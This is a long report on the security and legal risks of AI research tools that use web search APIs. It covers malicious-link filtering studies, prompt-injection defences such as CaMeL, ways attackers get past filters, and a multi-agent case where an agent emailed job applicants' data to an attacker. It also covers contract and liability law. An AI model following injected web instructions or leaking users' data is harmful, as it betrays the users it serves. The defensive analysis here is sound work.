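This is a large improvement for so few examples, and it suggests that the model had never learned what a deceptive address looks like. The music result indicates that what it learned doesn't carry over evenly. The percentages count only malicious addresses, so a filter that refused every address would score zero on all of them. Before using URLGuard, a tool maker would need to measure how many harmless addresses it refuses.

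The attackers in the test could change everything except the domain name. A filter that reads only the address would therefore miss a web hole, because an abandoned site keeps the same address when a stranger buys it.

### Seven search products and a filter for their answers

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, is the fullest test of filtering on real products. It covers ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, TextCortex, Grok, Doubao and Kimi.

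The researchers collected about 24,000 addresses from three databases of malicious websites, discarded those that no longer worked, checked the rest by hand and drew 100 at random. They used GPT-4o to turn each page into five keywords, and then to turn the keywords into a question a person might type. They entered these queries into all seven products and labelled every link in the responses.

Overall, 47% of the responses contained a malicious link, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. These rates are far above those in AIR's benchmark because every query came from a malicious page. They apply to subjects that malicious pages already target, many of them related to popular software, streaming and cryptocurrency.

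The products differed in how many malicious links they found and what share they used in their answers. With keyword queries, ChatGPT Search found about three malicious links per query, more than most of the others, but used only 13.2% of them. Perplexity found fewer and used 70.7%. Doubao also used most of the ones it found, but usually with a warning. Full questions were safer than keywords for most products, though not for Doubao and Kimi.

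Products gave less protection when the researchers submitted a link without a question. Grok had listed 49 of the malicious links only as background sources, but when the researchers submitted those links directly, it cited 48 of them in the answer. An analyst who pastes in a link and asks for a summary may therefore be less protected than one who asks a question.

Luo and colleagues also published fake websites. One described an invented cryptocurrency platform and included sample code that would send the user's secret key to the site's owners. Perplexity repeated the code with all eight language models the researchers tried. In another test, they built an "official" website about an invented subject and, three weeks later, a copy that was also labeled official but contradicted the first. All eight models treated the copy as genuine and warned users about the original.

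As in Shah and Ozgur's test, the subjects were invented, so the models had learned nothing about them in training.

#### How well the defence worked

The researchers then built an agent that checks an answer after the product has written it. The agent looks for signs of fraud in the text, tests each link with a detector, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. They ran it on 46 answers that cited a malicious link without a warning, and tried three detectors. PhishLLM looks for fake login pages. XGBoost, a small statistical model, scores 15 features, such as the address's length and the domain's age. HtmlLLM uses GPT-4.1 to read the address and the page's code.

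| Detector | Dangerous answers that got a warning (of 46) | Malicious links caught (of 83) | Harmless links flagged (of 121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only written guidance | 17 | – | – |
| PhishLLM | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| XGBoost | 46 | 83 | 83 |
| HtmlLLM | 36 | 67 | 13 |

XGBoost's perfect score means little because it also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless links. Using PhishLLM was worse than using no detector, perhaps because its verdicts led the agent to treat bad links as safe. HtmlLLM was the best compromise, catching 78% of the dangerous answers.

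Luo and colleagues report that their defence loses about 10.7% of the available information. This figure appears to come from HtmlLLM flagging 13 harmless links out of 121. A count of links is a poor measure of how much an answer suffers, because an analyst loses a lot if the flagged link is the only report of a rival's trial.

False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in ordinary use than in this test, where two links in five were malicious. Suppose the analyst's thirty searches return 300 links and one is malicious. At the same rates, HtmlLLM would have an 81% chance of catching it, and would also flag about 32 harmless ones. An analyst who found that nearly every warning was wrong would soon stop reading them. (The rate might well be lower for medical journals than for the sites in this test.)

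A customer could run this defence itself, since it needs only the finished answer and its links. It requires several more model calls for each answer and a visit to every page the answer cites.

#### Why a new provider doesn't solve the problem

All seven products returned malicious links, as did all eight search APIs in AIR's benchmark. A tool maker that switches to the provider with the best score will get fewer malicious links. But Perplexity found fewer malicious links than ChatGPT Search and cited a much larger share of them, so how the model handles results can matter more than which index it searches. Switching providers also doesn't fix the tool's own faults. If the tool includes the solubility problem in its queries, it will send the problem to the new provider instead.

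### Why filters offer no guarantee

The tool maker can add its own classifiers. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that compares the agent's actions and the results of its tools with what the user asked for. If a user asks about the weather and the agent tries to transfer money, the classifier stops the transfer. The developer sets how confident the classifier must be before it intervenes.

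This could work well against the hidden instruction to send out trial plans, because the analyst did not ask for that. It is a poor defence against a false claim about liver safety, since the claim concerns the subject of the analyst's question.

Every filter involves a choice about how strict to be. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to detect fake cookie banners that attackers could use to misdirect an agent. A narrowly worded check raised few false alarms but missed other kinds of attack, while a broader one interfered with ordinary tasks.

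Attackers can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter catches 80% of malicious pages, and an attacker publishes five that differ enough for the filter's results to be independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. An attacker who can buy access to the same filter can test pages in private and publish only one that passes.

Marking the text has a similar limit. Tabstack's *Hardening AI Web Agents* describes how the company, which runs web agents, puts tags around all text from the web and adds a warning to each block. The software always adds the tags, but they work only if the model responds to them.

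Filters are still useful. One that stops half of the attacks, like the filter Dong and colleagues tested, halves the harm from careless attackers. But a company with valuable secrets also has to plan for careful attackers, who may find ways around the filter.

### CaMeL, which keeps the text of web pages away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, structures the agent so that outside text can't determine what the agent does, instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which uses two language models and a program that runs between them.

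Suppose the analyst asks the tool to compare the company's liver results with those of three rivals.

1. The first model, the planner, sees the analyst's request and a description of the tools, but no web pages or files. It writes a short program: read the company's results, search for each rival, open the pages found, extract the liver figures, and write a comparison.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the actual calls to the search API.
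3. When the program needs to extract a figure from a page, it hands the page to the second model. This one has no tools, so it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin, and anything computed from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules. One rule might forbid opening any web address that depends on the company's files.

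If a page contains an instruction to look up the trial plans and send them to an outsider, only the second model reads it, and the program has no step for carrying out the instruction. If the instruction somehow got part of the plans into an address the program was about to open, the rule in step 5 would stop the call.

CaMeL doesn't check whether the information on a page is true. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still change the value that the second model returns. If a page gave a false liver figure, that figure would end up in the analyst's comparison even if every rule worked as intended.

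#### What it costs

The main drawback of these controls is that the agent can no longer finish some tasks. Early evaluations found a modest drop in completed tasks, but later results vary widely.

The first factor is the model. CaMeL's planner has to write a working program before it sees any data, and weak models do this badly. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. It completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as much text per task. One model's programs failed to run in 68% of cases. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on maintenance tasks for industrial equipment and found that CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

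The second is the security rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, so their agents had the fixed program but not the check in step 5. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the difference on 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% with the rules off and 37.5% with them on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks, with CaMeL completing 29 of 97. A research tool that reads private files and also opens web pages needs the rules, so the drug company should expect to lose more than the 13.4 points.

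With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded in tests by Xu and colleagues, compared with 2,322 without a defence. In *SecureClaw*'s tests of CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded.

CaMeL may be less suited to open-ended research than to banking. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from committing to a program too early, when the agent could see that it needed another step only after reading some results. Research tools are in that situation all the time. The planner can write a loop that searches for every compound named in the first results, but it can't plan for a surprise, such as a rival having merged with another company.

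#### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection depends on accurately tracking where each value came from. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter can lose the value's untrusted label and treat the result as trusted.

A larger gap appears when several agents work together, as they do in many deep research products. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL separately to three agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first two agents handled an attacker's instruction in the database as data and did not follow it. But the coordinator then put the summary, which still contained the instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the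 applicants' details to the attacker as well as the colleague.

In a broader test, attacks on such groups succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. When the researchers also made agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but the change lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

Newer designs try to reduce these drawbacks. Garby and colleagues built an agent that first runs its program on made-up data and can declare in advance that certain untrusted values are acceptable. Using GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks with its rules on, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded against CapLite, designed by Xu and colleagues, and it used less text than an undefended agent. However, it is a bad fit for research because it refuses to open any address the user didn't supply,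 and a research tool spends most of its time opening links it has just found.

The tool maker would have to build CaMeL or something like it into the product, and it can't if the model company's platform runs the search and feeds the results straight to the model. A small tool maker might get most of the benefit more cheaply by separating web search from private files. This needs no new software and also blocks the theft of the trial plans.

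### Watching the connection over time

Because controls can fail, the tool maker needs a log of each query, the provider that received it, the addresses returned, the text the model read, and any action that followed. The text matters because a website can show the tool one page and a human investigator another. If a page turns out to be malicious, the tool maker can use the log to find every report that relied on it.

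The log is also another copy of the analyst's thirty queries. If a tool maker requires zero retention from its search provider but keeps the queries itself for three years, they can still be exposed through its own log. The tool maker could delete the queries after a few weeks and keep the addresses for longer, or store the log in the customer's own systems.

#### Planting secrets as alarms

A tool maker can copy the Dragos experiment on a small scale by planting working keys to empty cloud accounts in its own search queries. The keys cost little, and the provider doesn't have to agree to an inspection, though the tool maker should check that its contract allows the test.

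A few dozen decoy keys may be enough to detect a theft. If a thief copies 30 of them and has a 10% chance of trying each one, the chance that at least one alarm goes off is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. No alarm goes off if the thief wants research secrets and tries none of the keys.

The tool maker could therefore plant bait for that kind of thief too. It might invent a compound code, mention it only in queries to one provider, and put a page about it on a website it controls. Anyone who read the query log and looked up the code would leave a trace there. The idea is untested, and it would produce false alarms because search providers' crawlers also visit pages. A visit from a rival's office network would be more suspicious.

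#### Rehearsing with a second provider

The tool maker should ask a second provider whether it uses the same upstream engine as the first, and sign the contract before an outage makes a backup urgent.

It should also send the second provider harmless questions regularly and repeat the assessor's tests on it, including the one that cuts off search halfway through a report.

Until an outage, the second provider should receive only these test questions. Some tool makers might prefer to split real queries between the two providers so that neither receives all thirty. But that would give intruders two logs to target, and one of them would still contain the query about the poorly soluble tablet.

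## What contracts and law assign

Suppose the controls fail, and an intruder steals the analyst's queries from the search provider and sells them to a rival. The drug company's contract with the tool maker probably limits what it can recover, and it has no contract with the search provider. Some legal duties apply whatever the contracts provide, but they mostly protect people who are injured or whose personal data leaks, and offer much less protection to a company that loses a secret.

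### The chain of contracts

The drug company has a contract with the tool maker, the tool maker has one with the search provider, and the search provider may have one with an upstream search engine. If search comes built into a model, the tool maker's contract is with the model company or a cloud platform, and the search provider is one contract further away.

A contract normally gives rights only to the parties that made it. They can agree to give rights to others, but suppliers often rule this out. Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) give no right or remedy to anyone except Brave and its direct customer. xAI (2025), which sells access to its Grok models, likewise tells business customers that it has no direct contract with their end users.

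The provider's restrictions apply to more parties than its promises do. Brave requires the tool maker to have its users agree in writing to restrictions much like those Brave places on the tool maker, and holds the tool maker liable for everything those users do. The drug company may therefore have to follow some of Brave's rules without being able to enforce any of Brave's promises.

That leaves the tool maker, which may have disclaimed responsibility for its suppliers' failures. AgenFleet runs AI agents for businesses, and its *Shared Responsibility Model* disclaims responsibility for security incidents caused by outside APIs that the agents call. If a connected tool returns malicious data, AgenFleet holds that tool's provider and the customer responsible. This is fairly reasonable because AgenFleet's customers choose which tools to connect, but it would be much less reasonable for a tool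 maker that chose the search provider itself.

### What search providers promise

Most search providers publish standard terms, which a small tool maker accepts by clicking a button. The table compares three sets. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. Tavily's terms of service are undated and may be older than its deal with the cloud company Nebius. The Bing column comes from Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025).

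| Term | Brave | Tavily | Microsoft (Grounding with Bing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of queries | To run the search service | Any lawful purpose, permanently | Whatever Microsoft's Privacy Statement allows |
| How long it keeps queries | No period in these terms | No period in these terms | Left to the Privacy Statement |
| Security promise | "Reasonable" safeguards for queries | Customer is responsible for the security of its data | Main security terms don't apply |
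| Deadline for reporting a break-in | None in these terms | None in these terms | None in these terms |
| Warranty | None; service is "as is" | None; service is "as is" | Left to the customer's main agreement |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the last 12 months | Fees paid in the last 3 months | Left to the customer's main agreement |
| Indemnity from the provider | Intellectual property claims about the API, but not about search results | None | Left to the customer's main agreement |

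Brave also has a separate data protection addendum, and large customers can often negotiate better terms than these.

Brave expressly refuses to warrant that its results are free of harmful code, so a tool maker whose product repeats a malicious page from those results would find it hard to argue that Brave had broken the contract. Even if buyers can reasonably expect screening for known malware, they need a written term that requires it.

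Brave's terms require each side to protect information that a reasonable person would recognise as confidential, during the contract and for two years afterwards. The tool maker could argue that this covers the stolen queries, including the analyst's query about a poorly soluble tablet. Brave might answer that the query looked like a student's. This difficulty arises when a secret emerges only from a series of ordinary searches.

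Tavily's confidentiality clause protects only Tavily's information and that of third parties, not the customer's queries. The company warns that outside suppliers of AI tools may receive queries without a duty to keep them confidential, and may train models on them. Tavily adds in its privacy policy that it sometimes passes queries to other search indexes when its own can't find the requested content. A tool maker that had promised the drug company confidentiality could not rely on these terms to keep that promise.

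With other providers, the protection depends on the plan. Exa's *Privacy Policy* allows it to use queries to improve its services, but Exa offers zero data retention on its Growth and Enterprise plans. The drug company should therefore ask which plan the tool maker bought. Valyu, a smaller search provider, caps its liability at £100 or less.

Terms can change quickly, as they did for Google's Grounding with Google Search, which bases a model's answers on Google results. An older version of the terms, quoted by Kakei in *Grounding with Google Search*, let Google store prompts, added context and answers for 30 days for debugging and testing. On 23 February 2026, Google Cloud reduced what it logs and clarified how long it keeps the logs, so a customer's review of the terms from January is now out of date.

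Google Cloud also lists the service among those covered by its extra indemnities for generative AI. These apply to claims that a product infringes somebody's intellectual property, so they would help if a publisher sued over an answer, but not if someone stole queries.

#### Terms that get in the way of security

Some standard terms conflict with the controls in the previous section, such as logging the text that the model read. Brave forbids customers to store search results, except briefly as needed for their software to run. It also forbids using the results to "benchmark" AI models or services, which might rule out some tests with malicious pages.

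Microsoft prohibits performance and stress testing that threatens its service's reliability, and Tavily forbids customers from disclosing any analysis of its service's performance. A tool maker that found that Tavily returned more malware than competing services might not be allowed to publish the result or even show it to the drug company.

These restrictions probably exist to stop customers from copying the index or overloading the service. A provider could keep that protection and still allow security logs and tests, so a tool maker should ask for a written exception before it starts logging or testing.

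### When search leaves the main data-protection agreement

Microsoft's data protection agreement, the contract that governs how it handles and secures customers' data, does not cover web search on its cloud. Customers may miss this because they often check a supplier's agreement and assume it covers the whole product.

In the April 2025 version of its main agreement, the Data Protection Addendum, Microsoft (2025) makes binding commitments about processing and security, which override its general Privacy Statement if the two conflict. But Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* exclude two services from the addendum and apply the Privacy Statement instead. These are Grounding with Bing and Web IQ, a limited-access service that returns search results directly to developers. Microsoft adds that customer data "will flow outside Customer's compliance and Geo boundary". A drug company that had paid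 to keep its data in Europe would lose that assurance whenever the tool searched the web.

The exclusion also changes Microsoft's legal role. Microsoft describes itself and the customer as independent controllers of any personal data in the searches, meaning that each decides how to use the data. Its terms allow it to collect a user's IP address along with the queries, times and results. According to Microsoft's documentation, Bing receives much less, but a customer that wants to rely on that should get it into the contract.

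A single query can fall under both sets of rules. Microsoft Search in Bing searched a company's own files and the public web at the same time. Under Microsoft's terms, the copy of a query sent to the company's files was protected customer data, but the identical copy sent to the public web was not.

Microsoft has made an exception for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents. itelio's *Copilot Studio product terms update for Bing query data* reproduces a notice in which Microsoft promised that, from February 2026, it would keep Bing queries from the product's signed-in users confidential and not use them for advertising, AI training or improving Bing. Microsoft's promises about Bing queries can therefore differ depending on which of its products sent them.

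Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also have separate provisions for search, which allow Google to collect and use extra data when a developer switches on Grounding with Google Search. The drug company should check whether each supplier's contract lists web search among its exceptions.

### Clauses that close some of the gaps

The drug company can't sign with every company in the chain, but it can use a flow-down clause to require the tool maker to obtain certain terms from the others. For example, if the tool maker promises to delete queries within 30 days, it must get at least the same promise from the search provider. A clause that only requires "appropriate" terms would be easier to satisfy with a click-through contract like Tavily's.

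A second common clause requires notice of new subprocessors. The tool maker might have to give 30 days' warning before it sends queries to a new company, and let the customer object. A customer that objects can often do nothing more than cancel, but the drug company could still use the month to disconnect its most secret projects.

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, lists its subprocessors and promises to tell customers about a personal data breach "without undue delay". A similar promise from the tool maker might not cover theft of the analyst's queries about protein X, because they do not appear to contain personal data. The drug company should ask for notice of any unauthorised access to its queries, whether or not they contain personal data.

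A fixed deadline is clearer than "undue delay", but deadlines add up along the chain. If the upstream engine, the search provider and the tool maker each have 72 hours to warn the next company, the drug company could learn of a break-in nine days after the engine discovered it. The deadline also runs only from discovery, so it is little use against intruders like those Dragos found, who went unnoticed for weeks or months.

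The drug company can also ask for audit rights. It probably can't get the right to visit the provider, but it could require the tool maker to obtain the provider's audit report every year and report any problems it finds.

Finally, the parties can agree on a higher liability cap for data loss than for other failures. The higher cap may achieve nothing if the contract also excludes the kind of loss the customer is likely to suffer. Brave and Tavily both exclude lost profits, whatever the cap. Most of what the drug company would lose to a rival is future profit, so it should ask its tool maker to agree explicitly to pay for the loss of confidential research. It should also ask for proof of insurance, since a start-up with $200,000 in the bank can't pay a $1 million claim, even if the cap allows one.

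### Who pays for a $2 million loss

Say the drug company loses $2 million because the rival files a patent first. It pays the tool maker $60,000 a year, and the contract caps the tool maker's liability at one year's fees. The tool maker pays the search provider $48,000 a year. If the provider's cap is three months' fees, like Tavily's, it comes to $12,000. (The loss, the contracts and the caps are invented.)

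Assume that the drug company can prove its loss, that both suppliers broke their contracts, and that neither contract excludes lost profits.

1. The drug company claims $2 million from the tool maker and receives $60,000.
2. The tool maker claims that $60,000 from the search provider and receives $12,000.
3. The tool maker is left with a loss of $48,000, and the drug company with a loss of $1.94 million.

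The drug company bears 97% of the loss, although it had never heard of the provider. The provider, which left the server open, pays 0.6%. The first row of this table shows this split, and the other rows show how different terms would change it.

| Contract terms | Drug company bears | Tool maker bears | Search provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of $60,000 and $12,000 | $1,940,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
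| Tool maker's cap raised to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $988,000 | $12,000 |
| Both caps raised to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Tool maker excludes its suppliers' failures | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

A customer with some bargaining power would probably get the terms in the second row. They help the drug company, but the provider still pays only $12,000 and has little added reason to secure its logs. The tool maker carries almost $1 million of risk from a server it can't inspect. Only the third row assigns most of the supplier's half to the company that could have prevented the theft, but few tool makers could persuade a large provider to agree to it.

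The last row shows why an exclusion can matter more than a cap. A tool maker that owes the drug company nothing has no loss to claim from the provider, so nobody makes the provider pay.

A break-in would also affect many customers at once. If 50 customers each claimed $60,000, the tool maker would owe $3 million. Tavily's cap applies to all of a customer's claims together, so under similar terms the tool maker would still recover only $12,000 from its search provider. A small tool maker might go bankrupt, and its customers would then recover less than their caps allow.

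Search providers have a reasonable argument for low liability caps. A provider that charges a fraction of a cent for a query can't know whether that query is worth nothing or $2 million. If it had to insure every query for the larger amount, all its customers would pay more, including those searching for restaurants. The drug company knows what its secret is worth and can insure it or keep it out of the tool. This argument justifies a cap for ordinary mistakes better than it justifies one for a provider that ignored repeated warnings about an open server.

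### European duties that contracts can't remove

Four EU laws could apply to a research tool's search connection. They cover different kinds of harm and start on different dates.

| Law | When it applies | Does it cover an outside search API? |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Since 25 May 2018 | Yes, if the API receives personal data |
| Product Liability Directive | To products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Probably, if it counts as part of the tool |
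| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Usually not, but the tool maker must consider the connection |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Only if it is used in a high-risk system |

#### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data for the controller. If the analyst asks about the doctors running a rival's trial, those questions contain personal data. The drug company is normally the controller, and the tool maker is its processor. A search provider that acts only on the tool maker's instructions is a subprocessor.

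Under Article 28, the tool maker needs the drug company's written authorisation to use a subprocessor. It must also impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor by contract, and it stays fully liable to the drug company if the subprocessor breaches them. For personal data, EU law therefore largely rules out the tool maker's defence that the flaw was in somebody else's system. Companies often cap their liability to each other, but these caps can't reduce what an affected doctor may claim.

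If the search provider is instead a controller, as Microsoft says it is for Grounding with Bing, Article 28 does not make the tool maker answerable for what the provider does with the data. The provider has its own legal duties to the doctors, but the drug company cannot control the data through a chain of instructions and contracts. It also needs a legal basis for disclosing the data to another controller.

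Under the GDPR, whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on who actually makes the decisions, not on what the company calls itself. A processor that starts using data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. Exa states that it does not treat queries as personal data for the purposes of privacy law, but that statement similarly doesn't determine whether they are. A query that names a living doctor and asks about that doctor's past trials would be personal data, though one about tablet coatings may not be.

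Some queries are harder to classify as personal data. In September 2025, in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A provider could therefore argue that queries arriving without account details are not personal data for it. But reporters identified an AOL user from the content of her searches, which suggests that providers should be careful with this argument.

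Anyone harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from a controller or processor. A processor is liable only if it broke one of its own duties or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. If several companies were responsible for the same damage, the person can recover the full amount from any of them, so a doctor claiming compensation would not have to trace the query through the chain of companies. The company that pays can then claim shares from the rest.

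In December 2023, in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a data theft does not automatically prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that the controller must prove that its security was appropriate. The second holding helps the doctor, who couldn't have inspected the server.

The GDPR also requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for breaches that pose serious risks.

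None of this helps the drug company much with protein X, because a company's research plan is not personal data. The GDPR would protect a doctor's name in the query log more strongly than the company's $2 million secret in the same log.

#### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. It covers software, including software that customers use over the internet. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the 1985 directive still applies to products marketed up to that date. A substantial update to an older product can bring it under the new rules.

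The directive also covers a "related service", meaning a digital service connected to a product, without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example it gives is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A search API that continuously supplies results to a research tool looks very similar. A related service counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, which includes authorising another company to supply it. A tool maker that signed up for a search API would struggle to deny that it had authorised the connection.

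If a defect in the search service makes the whole tool defective, an injured person can therefore claim from the tool maker and probably from the search provider. Each is liable for the full amount, and neither can use contract terms to limit the injured person's claim. The provider has a defence if the tool maker's design or instructions caused the defect.

But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The drug company's lost profits don't qualify. If an AI agent found malware through a search API and the malware destroyed someone's family photographs, that person might have a good claim.

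Liability for a wrong answer is harder to assign. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A research tool that recommends a dangerous dose to a patient differs from a newspaper because its software selected and wrote the advice, but no court has settled whether that makes the software defective.

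#### The Cyber Resilience Act and the product's edge

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to secure products with digital elements, including software, throughout their support period. The Act probably covers an AI research tool that customers install on a computer or phone, but a tool that runs only in a browser usually falls outside it as a service.

An installed product also includes any "remote data processing" that it needs to perform a function and that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for designing. A search service that the tool maker built, or hired a firm to build for it, is therefore part of the product. An ordinary search API is not, because its provider designed it independently for many customers. The Act's introduction confirms that cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not covered.

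The tool maker must still take care that components from other companies don't weaken its product's security. A search provider's connection library, the code that developers install to call the API, is clearly a component, but the remote search index probably isn't. A tool maker that finds a vulnerability in the library must report it to whoever maintains the code and deal with it in its own product.

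The Act also requires a product to process only the data it needs for its purpose, whether personal or not. A tool that adds the name of protein X to a search that would work just as well without it arguably breaks this requirement, which is one of the few rules that directly protect the drug company's secret. The requirement applies from December 2027, and regulators rather than the drug company would initially enforce it.

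Manufacturers already have to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A flaw in the connection library could trigger this duty, but a break-in at the provider's storage normally would not, because the storage isn't part of the tool maker's product.

#### A written agreement under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about suppliers like search providers. A company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system must sign a written agreement with the system's maker that specifies the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to meet its duties. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

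A product that searches the web for information on job applicants and ranks them would probably be high-risk. Its maker would then need an agreement with the search provider that offers more than an "as is" clause. The maker might need to know how the provider ranks results, whether it resells another index, and how to test the connection. The drug company's research tool is almost certainly not high-risk, so nobody would have to sign such an agreement for it.

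The rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to the two later dates in the table (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Makers of these systems can ask for the agreement now, but a search provider can refuse until those dates.

### Negligence and trade secrets in the United States

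The United States has no general equivalent of these European laws, so a drug company there would first consider suing for negligence. It would have to show that the search provider owed it a duty of care, that the provider was careless, and that the carelessness caused its loss.

The duty is the main obstacle. Courts in many states refuse to award negligence damages for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood, so they could not recover their lost income from the gas company. The drug company's loss is also only financial, and its connection to the search provider is even weaker.

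In one exception, from 1979, the same court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had closed it, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder knew whose business the delay would harm. A search provider usually doesn't know whose business a flaw would harm if it receives queries through a tool maker without names attached. A provider that had sold a special confidential service for that drug company's use would be more open to such a suit.

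#### Carelessness too serious for a cap

The tool maker does have a contract with the provider, and US courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses. They make exceptions for very serious misconduct, but these exceptions vary by state. New York law governs Tavily's terms, and in 1992 New York's highest court held that a company can't use liability caps to escape liability for gross negligence. The case concerned a fire alarm company whose dispatcher failed to pass on an alarm. California law governs Brave's terms, and its supreme court ruled in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for deliberate harm.

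Leaving a server open would usually count as ordinary negligence, so the liability cap would apply. If the provider left it open for months after several warnings, that would be closer to gross negligence.

The airline Delta is testing this limit on a larger scale. It claims to have lost more than $500 million when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled its computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, without deciding the claim's merits.

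#### Claiming from the thief and the rival

The drug company's best claim may be against the intruder and the rival. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue anyone who steals its trade secrets, or who acquires them knowing that someone else stole them. The drug company can claim its actual loss and ask a court to stop the rival from using the information. The tool maker's and provider's liability caps would not apply, because the rival is not a party to either contract.

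To win this claim, the drug company must find the rival, prove where the rival got the information, and show that it took reasonable measures to keep its plan secret. The rival's lawyers would search the contracts for evidence that the drug company had not taken such measures. If the tool maker had sent the queries under terms that let outside companies keep and reuse them, the rival could argue that the secret was no longer properly protected. A weak confidentiality clause could therefore defeat the drug company's claim against the rival as well as its claim against the supplier.

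#### Regulators that expect supplier oversight

US regulators usually hold a company responsible for checking its suppliers, but the rules vary by industry. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. In 2014 it settled a case against GMR Transcription Services, which had hired a contractor to type up medical recordings. The contractor stored the files on an open server that wasn't GMR's, and a search engine indexed them. The commission accused GMR of failing to check the contractor's security.

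Financial companies have more detailed duties. Under the commission's Safeguards Rule, lenders and other financial firms outside banking must choose suppliers that can protect customer information, require that protection by contract, and reassess the suppliers periodically. The federal banking regulators' guidance of June 2023 is similar and states that a bank remains responsible for activities it outsources.

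If a hospital used the research tool with patient records, the tool maker and any search provider that received the data on the tool maker's behalf would each have direct duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The tool maker would need a suitable contract with the hospital, and the search provider would need one with the tool maker. Exa offers HIPAA compliance only on its Enterprise plan, so a hospital would have to check which Exa plan the tool maker uses before allowing patient details in queries.

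A regulator would not recover the drug company's $2 million. But a search provider that wants banks and hospitals as customers has to negotiate terms on security, breach notice and oversight that it doesn't offer every customer. The drug company could ask its tool maker to buy search on those terms, even if no regulator requires it.
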